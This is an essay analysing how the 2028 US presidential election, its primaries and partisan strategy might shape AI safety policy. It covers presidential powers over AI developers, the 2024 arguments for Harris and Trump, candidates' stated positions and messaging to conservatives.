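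The institute has acknowledged that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire cites two studies that found AI capabilities doubling about every four months, and calculates that the best models will be 250 times more capable by the 2028 election. That is about eight doublings, or 32 months at that rate. But the best-known doubling figures measure the length of tasks AI can complete, and a model that can handle tasks 250 times as long would not necessarily have 250 times the effect on society.

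Very short timelines can weaken the case for concentrating on the 2028 presidential election. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, Trump and the Congress elected in 2026 will deal with it, and his successor will inherit the result. If it arrives in 2040, the president elected in 2028 could still improve the outcome by signing a good law in 2030, but later presidents would have time to undo that law or pass a better one.

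### What powers a president has over AI companies

The Defense Production Act gives presidents one of their most direct powers over AI developers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) explains that the three parts of the act still in force let the government put its orders ahead of a company's other orders, pay for production and demand information. Biden used the last of these powers to require developers to report on their large models. In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act to make Anthropic adapt its model to military needs.

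The courts might not allow either use. Critics of Biden's order argued that Congress wrote the act for shortages and production crises, not for continuous reporting on software. Trump revoked the order before the courts settled the question.

Export controls give a president power over the chips that developers need. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out that the president directly controls which goods need permission to leave the country, and that a company moving its own chips abroad would count as exporting them. In a declared emergency, the president could also freeze assets or block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A developer that disliked American rules would therefore struggle to escape them by moving.

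The government can also use its position as a customer to punish a company. When the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, other developers saw what could happen to them in a dispute with the government.

Threats like these can make a voluntary request hard to refuse. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that leading developers were cooperating with the White House in May partly to avoid "more draconian steps". The same week, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An earlier essay, *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, described a scenario much like this, in which government involvement starts with officials politely asking each laboratory to keep them informed.

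Trump's June 2026 order invited, but did not require, developers to give the government early access to their models. TechRadar's *The Trump White House is ready to regulate AI* describes this as "more or less demanding" access. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy publication, describes the order as typical of Trump, who makes deals with business leaders when he can't compel them. The Center for American Progress goes further and claims that Trump has taken control of frontier releases through "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime", without authority from Congress. The centre is a liberal opponent of the administration, and the order's text contains no licensing requirement. Still, a company that had seen how the government treated Anthropic would have good reason to provide access.

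These powers are better suited to stopping or delaying something than to building lasting regulation. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that a president could not create full oversight of frontier AI under existing law, because a comprehensive licensing scheme would normally need Congress. Courts can also suspend a president's actions, and a successor can revoke them. So the claim that presidents can shape the outcome is most plausible for a sudden crisis, in which a few weeks' delay or a call to a foreign leader might matter more than a statute.

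A government could also misuse these powers. Another essay from the Institute for Law & AI argues that AI could let a president control the whole executive branch by building the president's preferences into the systems that make its decisions. Those systems would replace officials who might have refused an order. A writer for the newsletter Nonzero says society needs a way to control AI without giving undue power to presidents or companies. A candidate's respect for legal limits may therefore matter as much as their concern about AI.

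### The AI risk case for Harris

People worried about AI argued for opposing candidates in the 2024 election. That September, a group of volunteers, many from AI safety circles, published a case for Kamala Harris. They thought there was a good chance that the next president would be in office during a decisive period for AI, since several heads of AI companies expected human-level systems before 2030.

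The volunteers preferred Harris mainly for her character and the people she would appoint. They rated her much better than Trump on respect for democratic norms, ability to recognise good arguments, and likelihood of not using powerful AI for personal gain. They rated Trump moderately better at getting projects done and more willing to try unusual policies, citing Operation Warp Speed, his programme to develop Covid vaccines quickly. They called the comparison "unclear" on understanding of AI risk. Harris had said in 2023 that AI might endanger humanity's existence, but she usually emphasised harms that were already happening.

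They then estimated how much donations could raise Harris's chance of winning. At $2,000 for each additional net vote, $10 million would add a net 5,000 votes. They used polls to estimate how likely Trump was to win Pennsylvania by fewer than 5,000 votes, and multiplied the result by a 35 per cent chance that Pennsylvania would decide the election. They also allowed for groups spending only a quarter of their money in Pennsylvania and the rest in states where it would have less effect. They concluded that $10 million would raise Harris's chance of winning by about 0.16 percentage points, with a range from 0.11 to 0.46.

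To turn this into an effect on catastrophic risk, the volunteers used numbers that they described as extremely rough and made up. They put the chance of artificial general intelligence before 2032 at 25 per cent. If it arrived, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 30 per cent under Harris and 35 per cent under Trump:

0.25 × (0.35 − 0.30) = 0.0125

A Harris victory would therefore reduce the risk by 1.25 percentage points. The estimate doubles this to 2.5 points to cover later AI risk, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Multiplying that by the 0.16-point increase in her chance of winning gives a reduction in risk of about 0.004 percentage points for each $10 million.

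### The EA case for Trump

An economist who had served on the AI policy committee of Project 2025, a conservative plan for a second Trump term, made the opposing case, for Trump, to effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. Much of his case concerned medicine, taxes and housing. For example, he thought Trump would be better for drug development because Harris had promised tighter price controls.

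He argued that Democrats were a coalition of interest groups, such as teachers' unions and trial lawyers, while Republicans were more of an ideological movement. Interest groups respond to harms their members already feel. Because the risks from general AI were still mostly theoretical, he thought a party guided by ideas would more easily anticipate them. He thought Democrats would be more likely to focus on bias and discrimination and to protect existing institutions from the changes AI would require.

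He also reported that the Project 2025 committee took general AI and its risks seriously. He thought most Republican legislators were optimistic about technology, but that their dislike of big technology companies could turn them against AI at any time. He wanted the United States to get general AI before China, and he thought Trump's plans for more energy and better-protected AI systems would make that more likely.

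The volunteers and the economist disagreed less about AI than about what makes a good president in a crisis. The volunteers feared a reckless leader with too much power, while the economist feared a cautious one whom interest groups would hold back. Someone's answer probably depends on whether they think the main danger is too little restraint or too little speed, and AI could plausibly require both restraint and speed.

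### How the predictions turned out

Both cases got some things right:

| Expectation in 2024 | Case | What had happened by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump would repeal Biden's AI order on his first day | Harris | He did |
| Trump's position was hard to predict and could swing towards concern | Harris | He resisted safety rules in 2025, then sought early access to models and outside audits in 2026 |
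| Elon Musk might make Trump take AI risk more seriously | Harris, as a possibility | Musk lobbied against a draft order on frontier models in May 2026 but supported calls for restraint in September |
| Dislike of big technology companies could turn Republicans against AI | Trump | Many populists and governors turned, but the White House did not |
| Republicans would be better at anticipating theoretical risks | Trump | The administration acted mainly after new hacking capabilities and incidents had appeared |
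| Democrats would concentrate on bias and discrimination | Trump | Democratic-led states passed three laws on frontier models, though many Democrats emphasised other harms |
| Trump's allies would protect advanced AI from foreign rivals | Trump | He allowed Nvidia to sell powerful chips to approved Chinese customers |

The case for Harris predicted Trump's behaviour somewhat better, partly because it predicted less. Its claim that he was unpredictable was unlikely to prove wrong. The case for Trump was right that AI safety would not divide voters neatly into left and right, but its prediction about which party would act on theoretical risks looks poor so far. California's Democratic legislature was debating catastrophic risk in 2024, while Trump's government sought early access to models only after Mythos.

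This record suggests that candidates' promises predict their early actions more reliably than their later ones. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order, but not to do anything like the September 2026 accord. The record does not show that Harris would have been the safer president. Nobody knows how she would have responded to Mythos or the attack on Hugging Face, and a Republican Congress might have rejected a law proposed by a Democratic White House out of loyalty to Trump.

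The volunteers also expected a close election, and it was. Harris lost Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, which together would have made her president, by a total of about 230,000 votes. At $2,000 a vote, donors would have needed to spend roughly $460 million more, in exactly the right places. An extra $10 million would not have changed the result. This is consistent with the 0.16-point estimate, which implied that the money would almost certainly make no difference.

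### What a small chance of changing an election is worth

A similar calculation for a future election shows which assumptions matter. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose that a donation raises the safer candidate's chance of winning by 0.0016, or 0.16 percentage points. Suppose also that transformative AI has a 0.3 chance of arriving during the term, and that a catastrophe would then be 0.02 less likely under the safer candidate. The reduction in the chance of catastrophe is:

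0.0016 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.0000096

This is about 1 in 104,000. The calculation assumes that the donor knows which candidate is safer. If the donor is only 70 per cent confident, there is a 30 per cent chance that the money helps the more dangerous candidate. Assuming that the difference between the candidates is equally large either way, the expected benefit falls to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of the original:

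0.0000096 × 0.4 = 0.00000384

That is about 1 in 260,000. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, a reduction of that size would save about 31,000 lives on average. A $10 million donation would then save lives for about $325 each, far less than the several thousand dollars that well-regarded health charities typically need to save one. This is why some donors take such tiny probabilities seriously.

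It is also why the result is suspect. Nobody has measured the 0.02, and a donor could easily choose a number ten times larger or smaller. With the Forecasting Research Institute's longer timelines, the chance of arrival would be about 0.07 instead of 0.3, and the benefit would fall by more than three quarters. The donor's confidence about which candidate is safer matters even more. At 50 per cent the benefit disappears, and below that the donation does harm on average. The 2024 cases show that well-informed people who cared about the same risk could support opposite candidates.

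The formula also leaves out side effects. The volunteers who supported Harris acknowledged that donations could make the AI safety community look partisan and reduce its influence under Trump. If that raised the risk of catastrophe under Trump by 1 in 100,000, and he had even odds of winning, the average increase in risk would be 1 in 200,000, which is more than the whole benefit of donating at 70 per cent confidence. For most donors, finding out which candidate is safer would be worth more than a precise estimate of what a vote costs.

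### The case for concentrating on the 2028 primaries

Some AI safety advocates now argue for getting both parties to nominate someone who is concerned about AI. They think presidents can act faster than Congress, and that a president who saw AI as a threat to their own family would probably use that power. On this view, which party wins matters less than whether its nominee understands the danger.

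Primaries have three advantages over the general election for this purpose. Candidates have to distinguish themselves from others in their own party, so a new issue is more useful to them. The leading contenders haven't settled on their advisers and policies, so advocates still have time to influence them. And advocates who succeed in both parties don't have to guess which one will win.

The Democratic contest also looks close enough for a small group of voters to matter. Womenz Mag's *Jon Ossoff leading Kamala Harris to become Dems' 2028 presidential candidate* (2026) reports a November poll by Emerson College in which Ossoff had 17 per cent, Harris 16, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez 15, Pete Buttigieg 14 and Gavin Newsom 11. If 4 per cent of primary voters chose mainly on AI and backed the same candidate, they could change the order of the first four. But the poll's margin of error is larger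 than the gaps between those four, and nobody had formally entered the race.

### What Democratic contenders have said

Several Democrats took clearer positions after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and warned that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026) counts at least 22 elected leaders, mostly Democrats, who responded directly to him within a day. Illinois governor JB Pritzker said the threat AI poses to humanity was "becoming more clear" and called for immediate action. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut said companies were in "a blind race to build a death machine first" but that regulation could let research continue safely.

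Buttigieg, a former transport secretary, said on television that AI "of course" poses a threat to humanity. He wants federal rules like those for nuclear energy and aviation, and "a kill switch on rogue AI". Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in the House, proposed creating an agency to certify models and imposing criminal penalties for releasing uncertified ones. His proposal is among the strictest from any likely contender, and it would require Congress to act.

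Newsom has moved furthest from his earlier position. He vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but the day after Coxon resigned he announced "first-in-the-nation AI safeguards". On 18 September he ordered officials to speed up two new AI laws and explore whether developers should have to build in a kill switch, which is similar to a requirement in SB 1047. He has urged Trump and Congress to adopt California's rules or treat them as a minimum. Earlier in the year he focused more on jobs. Quartz's *Potential Democratic and Republican candidates are beginning to stake out positions* describes his May order to study job training and "universal basic capital", which would give people a share of the wealth AI creates.

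Ocasio-Cortez supports some of the strictest measures for different reasons. She and Khanna co-sponsor the House version of Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. She told supporters that safety concerns "must be taken seriously" and asked for strict standards and public oversight, but added that "the biggest threat to humanity are the tech oligarchs themselves". As president she might well slow AI development, but her statements give less reason to expect her to prioritize preventing loss of control.

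Ossoff has asked the White House to make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder for someone to build a biological weapon with AI's help. In 2023 he warned that AI could cause political instability and cyberattacks but might also produce lifesaving drugs. It is less clear what rules he would impose on AI developers. Harris's best-known statements on AI also include no detailed recent proposal, and her 2023 speech is dated because AI has changed quickly since then.

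Others have said more about the economic effects of AI. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, who also responded to Coxon, published a roadmap that includes a trust fund for retraining workers and building infrastructure. Maryland governor Wes Moore has a plan to protect people, workers and children. Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro wants data centres to pay for their own energy. These policies may be popular, but we can learn little from them about what the three politicians would do with a dangerous model.

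### What Republican contenders have said

Vice President JD Vance has the longest record on AI of any leading Republican contender. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Where the candidates stand on AI*, finds his position very consistent since his Paris speech, where he warned European leaders against burdensome regulation. Vance thinks AI could make workers more productive and raise their wages, and that it "will never replace human beings". When AI executives asked for government oversight in September 2026, he said it felt like a "Trojan horse". He suspects large companies want rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

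Vance told Air Force Academy graduates to be "jealous and selfish" about keeping humans in charge of decisions in war, Quartz reports. He has also read *AI 2027*, so he already knows the idea that humans could lose control of AI. Safety advocates would still have to persuade him that rules could reduce that danger without entrenching the largest companies. California's law exempts small developers from its heavier duties, and a similar exemption would answer part of his objection.

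Secretary of State Marco Rubio led the Republican field with 44 per cent in the Emerson poll, but he has said very little about AI policy. He has long been hard on China, so he might favour tight export controls, but his record on China doesn't show whether he would require American companies to test their models.

Florida governor Ron DeSantis is the clearest alternative to Vance. He has defied Trump over state AI laws but has not proposed strict rules on frontier models. AlterNet's *Trump’s MAGA successor 'handcuffed' by increasingly 'problematic' policy*, which summarises a Politico article, names DeSantis, Josh Hawley and Utah governor Spencer Cox as opponents of unchecked AI expansion. Vance can't easily join them while he serves under Trump. Hawley has proposed the strictest safety bill of the three, but it isn't clear that he will run.

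The Democratic contenders are generally more willing than the Republicans to call for compulsory rules, but the differences within each party are also large. Khanna wants federal certification, while Shapiro's plan is about electricity. Hawley wants compulsory evaluations, while Vance distrusts the idea. If these people run, a primary voter who cares about AI safety will have a real choice in either party.

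### Objections to the primaries strategy

One objection is that too few voters care. McGuire calls AI "a total nonfactor" in the 2024 election and notes that it was missing from Gallup's list of the most important issues. By contrast, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites the midterm exit poll on AI and data centres as a reason for the Senate to make AI a priority. Stokel-Walker also cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 42 per cent of registered voters said limiting data centre construction was very important or the most important issue to them. Both polls measure concern about data centres more than concern about catastrophic risk.

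Supporters of the strategy reply that public concern can change abruptly, as it did in early 2020, when Covid became the main issue in politics within weeks. McGuire expects AI to be the most important issue of 2028 because of job losses, misuse and surveillance. Lehane (2026), in *Special Edition*, also calls it the number one issue, though as OpenAI's head of global affairs he has an interest in how candidates approach it. It is reasonable to prepare for such a change, but voters angry about jobs could choose a candidate who promises income support and does not regulate frontier models.

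Another objection is that candidates' statements are unreliable. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reported that Democratic hopefuls were dodging Sanders's call for a pause in August 2026, and that some strategists feared the party would be caught unprepared. Within three weeks, several of the hopefuls were warning about threats to humanity. They may have learned something from Coxon or noticed that the subject had become popular. Trump's statements are also hard to interpret, since he reportedly called fears about AI "a hoax" on 14 September and signed a safety accord two weeks later.

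Advocates answer that even an insincere promise can have effects. A candidate who campaigns on AI safety will probably hire people who believe in it and who may later shape policy. Repeating a position in public can also make a candidate more likely to believe it. Voters can reduce the problem of insincere promises by giving more weight to politically risky actions, such as signing a law that donors oppose. By that standard, Newsom's signature on SB 53 counts for more than a television interview, and his earlier veto also counts.

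Critics also doubt that enough contenders are concerned about losing control of AI. Most potential presidents are already well known, and two years is probably too short to turn an obscure expert into a nominee. Advocates respond that they can try to persuade the people who are already likely to run. Newsom's change of position suggests that such people can be persuaded, if not by advocates then at least by events. But a candidate who accepts that AI will be enormously powerful might conclude that the United States should build it faster, so advocates who only convince a president that AI matters could make a race with China more likely. They would also need to convince the president that winning the race isn't enough if nobody can control the result.

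Many advocates worry most that a campaign could make AI safety partisan. A nominee who raises the subject will usually do so to attack the other party. Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, describe Democrats already using anxiety about AI to rally voters. Riccardi, in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*, reports that the Democratic group Tomorrow Together has begun a $1.1 million research project on how to talk to voters about AI. The group spent $6.5 million in the midterms on candidates who wanted more regulation. Its co-founder Rob Flaherty said voters hadn't known which party to trust at the start of the campaign, but that Trump had since given Democrats the lead.

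Supporters of the primaries strategy reply that a contest within a party doesn't have to set Democrats against Republicans. If DeSantis challenged Vance over AI, Republican voters would hear arguments for regulation from someone on their own side. Some advocates would put more effort into Republicans so that Democrats don't become the only party associated with safety. This protection against partisanship would weaken after the primaries, when each nominee has an incentive to emphasise whatever divides the parties. It would last longest if both nominees had already promised compulsory safety tests, because neither could then attack the other for supporting them. Such promises would also serve the advocates' aim of making the general election matter less for AI safety.

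## Whether advocates should seek support from one party or both

Advocates who want AI safety to matter in the 2028 primaries have to decide how closely to align with each party. Some think AI safety should have no party identity. Others want committed Republicans and committed Democrats to take it up in greater numbers, and a few would ally with one party, usually the Democrats. They disagree partly about the example of environmental policy, which had strong support in both American parties until the 1990s and now divides them.

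### Keeping AI safety free of a party identity

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay from before the midterms, describes a hypothetical astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50 per cent chance of hitting Earth. She warns Congress and raises money to deflect it, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. People start to doubt the threat because they assume that anyone who believed in it would be too preoccupied to think about zoning. The essay compares her to AI safety researchers who comment publicly on housing, foreign policy and campus disputes.

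The author thinks advocates can't stay out of politics, because they are asking governments to regulate some of the world's richest companies. In the author's view, they should take part in "load-bearing" politics, such as licensing and treaties, and avoid "hobby" politics, which covers everything else. Safety organisations should therefore take no position on other issues, and people in public roles should keep their other causes to themselves. The author also wants the movement to cultivate supporters on the left and the right, because a message that appeals to everyone won't keep an issue bipartisan once powerful interests want to divide the parties over it.

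*You're an AI Expert, Not an Influencer* adds that opponents can use one advocate's unrelated opinions to discredit everyone else in the field. Max Winga makes a similar argument and cites the Pentagon's attacks on Anthropic as "woke". The example is weak because that dispute was about military and surveillance uses of Anthropic's models, so silence about unrelated politics might not have prevented it.

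Advocates also disagree about how closely to align with AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as biased algorithms. Many Republicans associate the field with the left, so some advocates would neither merge with it nor appear hostile to it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) warn against treating ethics and safety as rival camps, and cite climate change and Covid as issues that were recently politicised.

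### Open partisans in both parties

Some effective altruists think that political neutrality has harmed their community more than it realises. Prominent members rarely discuss politicians in public, so newcomers may conclude that elections matter little, and researchers have little funding to study what a particular government is likely to do. These critics would keep most organisations neutral but want more people who care about AI safety to be openly Republican or Democratic.

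Some advocates expect politicians to listen more to people who already agree with them on other issues. A Republican senator may take a warning about AI more seriously from someone who has campaigned with him for lower taxes than from a researcher who claims to have no politics. Many industries lobby both parties through such allies, and Public First did much the same by funding candidates in both.

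This advice conflicts with the rule about keeping other causes private. That rule would require a safety advocate who strongly supports gun rights to keep quiet about it, but the same opinion could help the advocate gain access to Republican offices. The conflict shrinks if the two apply to different people, with researchers keeping their other causes private and lobbyists speaking as party members.

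Recruiting Republicans is harder than recruiting Democrats. In 2024 the technology company AE Studio, which works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists. *Making a conservative case for alignment* reports that more than 98 per cent of them did not identify as conservative. That figure includes moderates and libertarians as well as people on the left, but it still leaves very few people who could credibly speak to Republicans as one of their own.

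Open partisanship can also damage careers. *Eric Neyman's Shortform* encouraged donations to Alex Bores but told readers to study the career implications first. It warned that backing a challenger to a powerful incumbent could hurt people who might work on federal policy.

### Choosing one party

Supporters of a partisan strategy point out that one party has enacted much major policy over the other's opposition. A party that adopts an issue brings voters, donors and staff to it, and can make small gains even when out of power. An idea that both parties mildly like may get nowhere, because neither has much reason to spend time on it. Most bills with sponsors from both parties fail, which gives this argument some support.

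A reader who replied to *Second Cause* argued for joining the left. The reader thought that the left already wants to restrict AI, and that safety researchers who belonged to it would have been warier of commercial motives, so fewer would have joined the companies that are now racing each other.

The essay's author answered that much of the left considers AI a scam rather than a danger, and that most employees of AI companies are fairly apolitical and enjoy the work. The author added that some politicians on the right, such as Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis, worry about AI, and that Republicans would hold power until at least 2028. The midterms weakened the last point, since Democrats will soon control Congress, but Trump will still be able to veto their bills.

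### What partisanship did to environmental policy

*Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, finds that becoming partisan did not help the movement. In 1990 more than 70 per cent of each party's supporters wanted the government to spend more on the environment. Over the next 20 years Republican support fell sharply while Democratic support stayed roughly constant, so total support declined.

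Congress also passed far fewer major environmental laws after the 1980s. The Senate ratified four environmental treaties unanimously in the 1970s and 1980s. Between 1989 and 2001 the United States signed four more that the Senate did not ratify, including the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases.

Presidents reversed each other's climate policies. Bill Clinton's administration negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, and George W. Bush declined to carry it out. Barack Obama's administration negotiated the Paris Agreement. Donald Trump withdrew from it, Joe Biden rejoined it, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025.

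This is good evidence that partisanship didn't make environmentalism more popular or more successful in Congress, but weaker evidence that partisanship caused the decline. Congress may have passed the easiest and most popular laws first, and the parties grew further apart on nearly everything over the same period. AI Impacts also built its count mainly from official lists of environmental statutes, so the count could miss climate policy made through taxes and subsidies.

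### Why the parties divided over climate change

*Second Cause* blames the partisan split over climate change on fossil fuel companies that paid to make it a left-wing cause, remedies that suited the left, and activists who also took up every other left-wing cause. Political scientists have found more evidence for a different explanation, what party leaders said about the issue.

*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an automated analysis of news coverage from 1986 to 2014. It found that messages from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in climate scepticism, including among Republicans. Big Think reports that Democratic messages in favour of climate science preceded rises in Republican scepticism, and that changes in opinion did not predict changes in the messages. A survey experiment with about 3,000 Americans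 also supported the idea that Republicans were reacting against Democrats.

According to Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecula found relatively little evidence that the industry's misinformation campaign directly reached or influenced the public. Industry money could still have had an effect through politicians. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* (Karol, 2018) used an environmental group's scorecards of votes in Congress since 1969 to show members sorting into strongly pro-environment and anti-environment camps. According to LSE (2024), both parties at first had similar proportions of people who expected to win or lose from environmental policy.

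*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that conservatives who follow the news closely are more likely than other conservatives to doubt climate change, but no more likely to doubt evolution. Political leaders seem to have much less influence over beliefs that people hold for other reasons, such as religion. Some conservatives object to superintelligence on religious grounds, so they might keep opposing it even if Trump signaled that AI is good, though nobody has tested this.

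Some of these causes are present for AI, but not all of them:

- **Industry opposition** is less united than it was on climate. Anthropic has funded the campaign for stricter rules, and OpenAI testified for the Illinois law. A coal company can't sell coal without emissions, whereas an AI company can pass a safety test and keep selling its product. A long pause in development would threaten its business much more, and would probably unite more of the industry.
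- **Remedies** for AI risk also involve regulation and international agreements, which Democrats like more. But export controls, tests for national security and the defence of state laws appeal to many Republicans.
- **Party leaders' messages** are the most worrying similarity. Democrats preparing to run in 2028 are starting to attack Republicans over AI, which is the kind of message that preceded Republican scepticism about climate change. Republican voters also hear warnings about AI from leaders in their own party, however, and most still wanted compulsory safety reviews in mid-2026.
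- **Activists' conduct** has the weakest evidence behind it. Few voters read AI researchers' posts. Congressional staff and journalists might, so unrelated opinions could still cost an advocate a meeting or an ally.

Researchers also don't yet see the kind of division over AI that exists over climate change. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, note that AI has not become strongly polarising in advanced democracies. If AI does become polarising, the division may be hard to reverse. In Magnus's model of American opinion on climate change, social pressure matters much more than the media, so people whose friends and neighbours share a party's view may keep it even if news coverage changes.

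### How much advocates can control

Some people who follow AI policy think advocates' behaviour has little effect on whether the issue becomes partisan. They expect AI to divide the parties by 2028 simply because voters will care about it more. In a two-party system with primaries, politicians have strong reasons to turn any important issue against their opponents.

If public attention makes an issue partisan, advocates should try to get laws passed while few people are watching. Congress sometimes passes bipartisan bills quietly for this reason. But advocates can't keep a low profile and also make AI a major issue in the presidential primaries.

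People disagree about how much advocates' choices contributed to Republican opposition to Biden's executive order on AI safety. Some think advocates damaged their own cause by working with a Democratic administration on an order that no Republican had endorsed. Others think Republicans mainly disliked regulation and wanted to reject whatever Biden had done, so their opposition to AI safety itself was weak. Trump's requests in 2026 for early access to models and outside audits fit the second explanation better. Even so, advocates can look for a Republican co-sponsor with little effort, and having one makes it harder for Republicans to dismiss a proposal as a Democratic idea.

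Another objection is that the climate comparison relies too heavily on American politics. Another reader of *Second Cause* noted that prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, were about evenly split on climate action. The reader suggested that AI might instead divide nationalists from internationalists. The party split over international coordination in the Fox News poll gives this some support. Advocates of a treaty may therefore face a partisan fight even if advocates of safety tests don't.

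### What each strategy can deliver

Winning over one party is unlikely to produce a federal safety law soon, because Democrats will still be four votes short of the 60 they need in the Senate. A Democratic president elected in 2028 would face the same problem unless the party won more seats or senators changed their rules. Budget reconciliation would avoid the 60-vote rule, but compulsory safety tests probably wouldn't qualify for it.

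A party in control can act alone more easily through executive orders and state legislatures than through Congress. Executive orders are easy to undo, as when Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. California's AI safety law is more secure, because a new governor couldn't repeal it alone and Democrats dominate the state legislature.

Federal laws passed by one party have a mixed record of surviving once the other party takes power. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act, which expanded health insurance, in 2010 without any Republican votes, and Republicans failed to repeal it in 2017. Democrats also passed large clean energy subsidies in 2022 without Republican votes, but Republicans cut many of them in July 2025, in the same bill from which the Senate had removed the AI moratorium.

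The Affordable Care Act survived attempts to repeal it partly because millions of people would have lost their insurance. If an AI safety law succeeded, fewer people would know they had benefited, since people don't notice disasters that never happen. Companies that had already paid to comply might defend the law, especially if repeal meant facing different rules in every state.

Laws with support from both parties, such as South Korea's AI law, are usually less likely to be repealed. But winning that support often requires concessions, such as the FRONTIER Act's limits on state laws.

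The value of a lasting law depends on when the danger comes. Suppose that a moderate bipartisan law has a 20 per cent chance of passing and would last eight years, while a stricter law from one party has a 10 per cent chance and would last four. The expected time in force is:

Bipartisan law: 0.20 × 8 = 1.6 years

One-party law: 0.10 × 4 = 0.4 years

If the risk is the same every year, the stricter law would have to reduce it four times as much per year as the bipartisan law to be equally valuable. If all the danger came in the first four years, the bipartisan law's later years would add nothing, and the stricter law would only need to reduce the risk twice as much per year. The numbers are invented, and advocates can sometimes pursue both laws. But the example shows why people who expect transformative AI very soon may be more willing to accept a policy that the next president could undo.

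### Making the case to conservatives

AE Studio began pitching AI safety to Republican lawmakers in the months before the 2024 election. It argued that preventing human extinction is conservative in the most basic sense, because it preserves what earlier generations built. It also argued that an AI nobody can control would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese AI would, and that alignment research could make American AI more useful.

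AE Studio says Republican policymakers became much more engaged once they understood how little anyone knows about the inner workings of AI models, and that examples of poor security at AI companies and of Chinese theft also helped. Some policymakers then suggested solutions themselves, such as more money for the government's AI Safety Institute. AE Studio advises advocates to send real conservatives to meet these policymakers, not people pretending to be conservative.

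AE Studio's account is encouraging but weak evidence, because the company is describing its own efforts and reports no changed votes. It also recommended large government funding for neglected approaches to alignment, which it acknowledges is its own line of work. More importantly, it told Republicans that AI safety did not require slowing progress, and it preferred light regulation. Someone persuaded by this case might support funding research but still vote against compulsory tests, so the framing may succeed partly because it drops the demands that Republicans dislike.

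Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, was much more hostile to the industry at the National Conservatism conference in September 2025. According to *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*, he called for a holy war against AI developers, whom he described as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". After Miller (2025) published *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, the writer Kaj Sotala objected that much of it demonised people who build AI instead of looking for common ground. Miller's language might appeal to Republicans who already distrust technology companies, but it would make an alliance with the party's technology faction harder.

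Voters seem to respond to moral and anti-elite messages. Toscano and Stone showed Americans statements about AI without naming the speakers. Among all voters, 60 per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment, and 44 per cent agreed with Josh Hawley that AI works against ordinary workers and serves a rich elite. Only 32 per cent agreed with Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. But the Pope's statement is hard to disagree with, and agreeing with it doesn't commit anyone to a particular law.

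An anti-elite message may also cross party lines in Britain. *UK Compass* found that presenting AI regulation as a way to rein in technology billionaires was the only framing it tested that appealed to both Green and Reform voters. But the people it attracts might be satisfied with higher taxes on billionaires and care little about testing frontier models.

Competition with China is a harder subject for advocates who want to win over Republicans. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters in an April 2026 survey would accept stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead, but that Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. One reader of AE Studio's article suggested presenting international agreements as deals that serve American interests, and noted that Ronald Reagan had negotiated arms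 control with the Soviet Union.

The most direct evidence on how conservatives respond to arguments about catastrophic risk comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen to a message. Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in late July, then more in August with a revised script.

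In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. This is a little surprising, because Democrats had come to distrust AI companies more than Republicans did. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Conservatives then found catastrophic risk much more plausible.

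Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation and preferred specific measures, such as incident reports and a "kill switch", to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. Liberals also supported the specific measures, though some doubted that the government would enforce them competently.

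Between the two rounds, Engagious also changed the script to acknowledge that AI risk sounded like science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. The tests therefore can't isolate the effect of the Hugging Face story, and focus groups are too small to represent all conservatives. But most participants had not heard of the break-in before their session, so advocates may persuade more conservatives by explaining incidents that have already happened than by citing the fears of technology executives.
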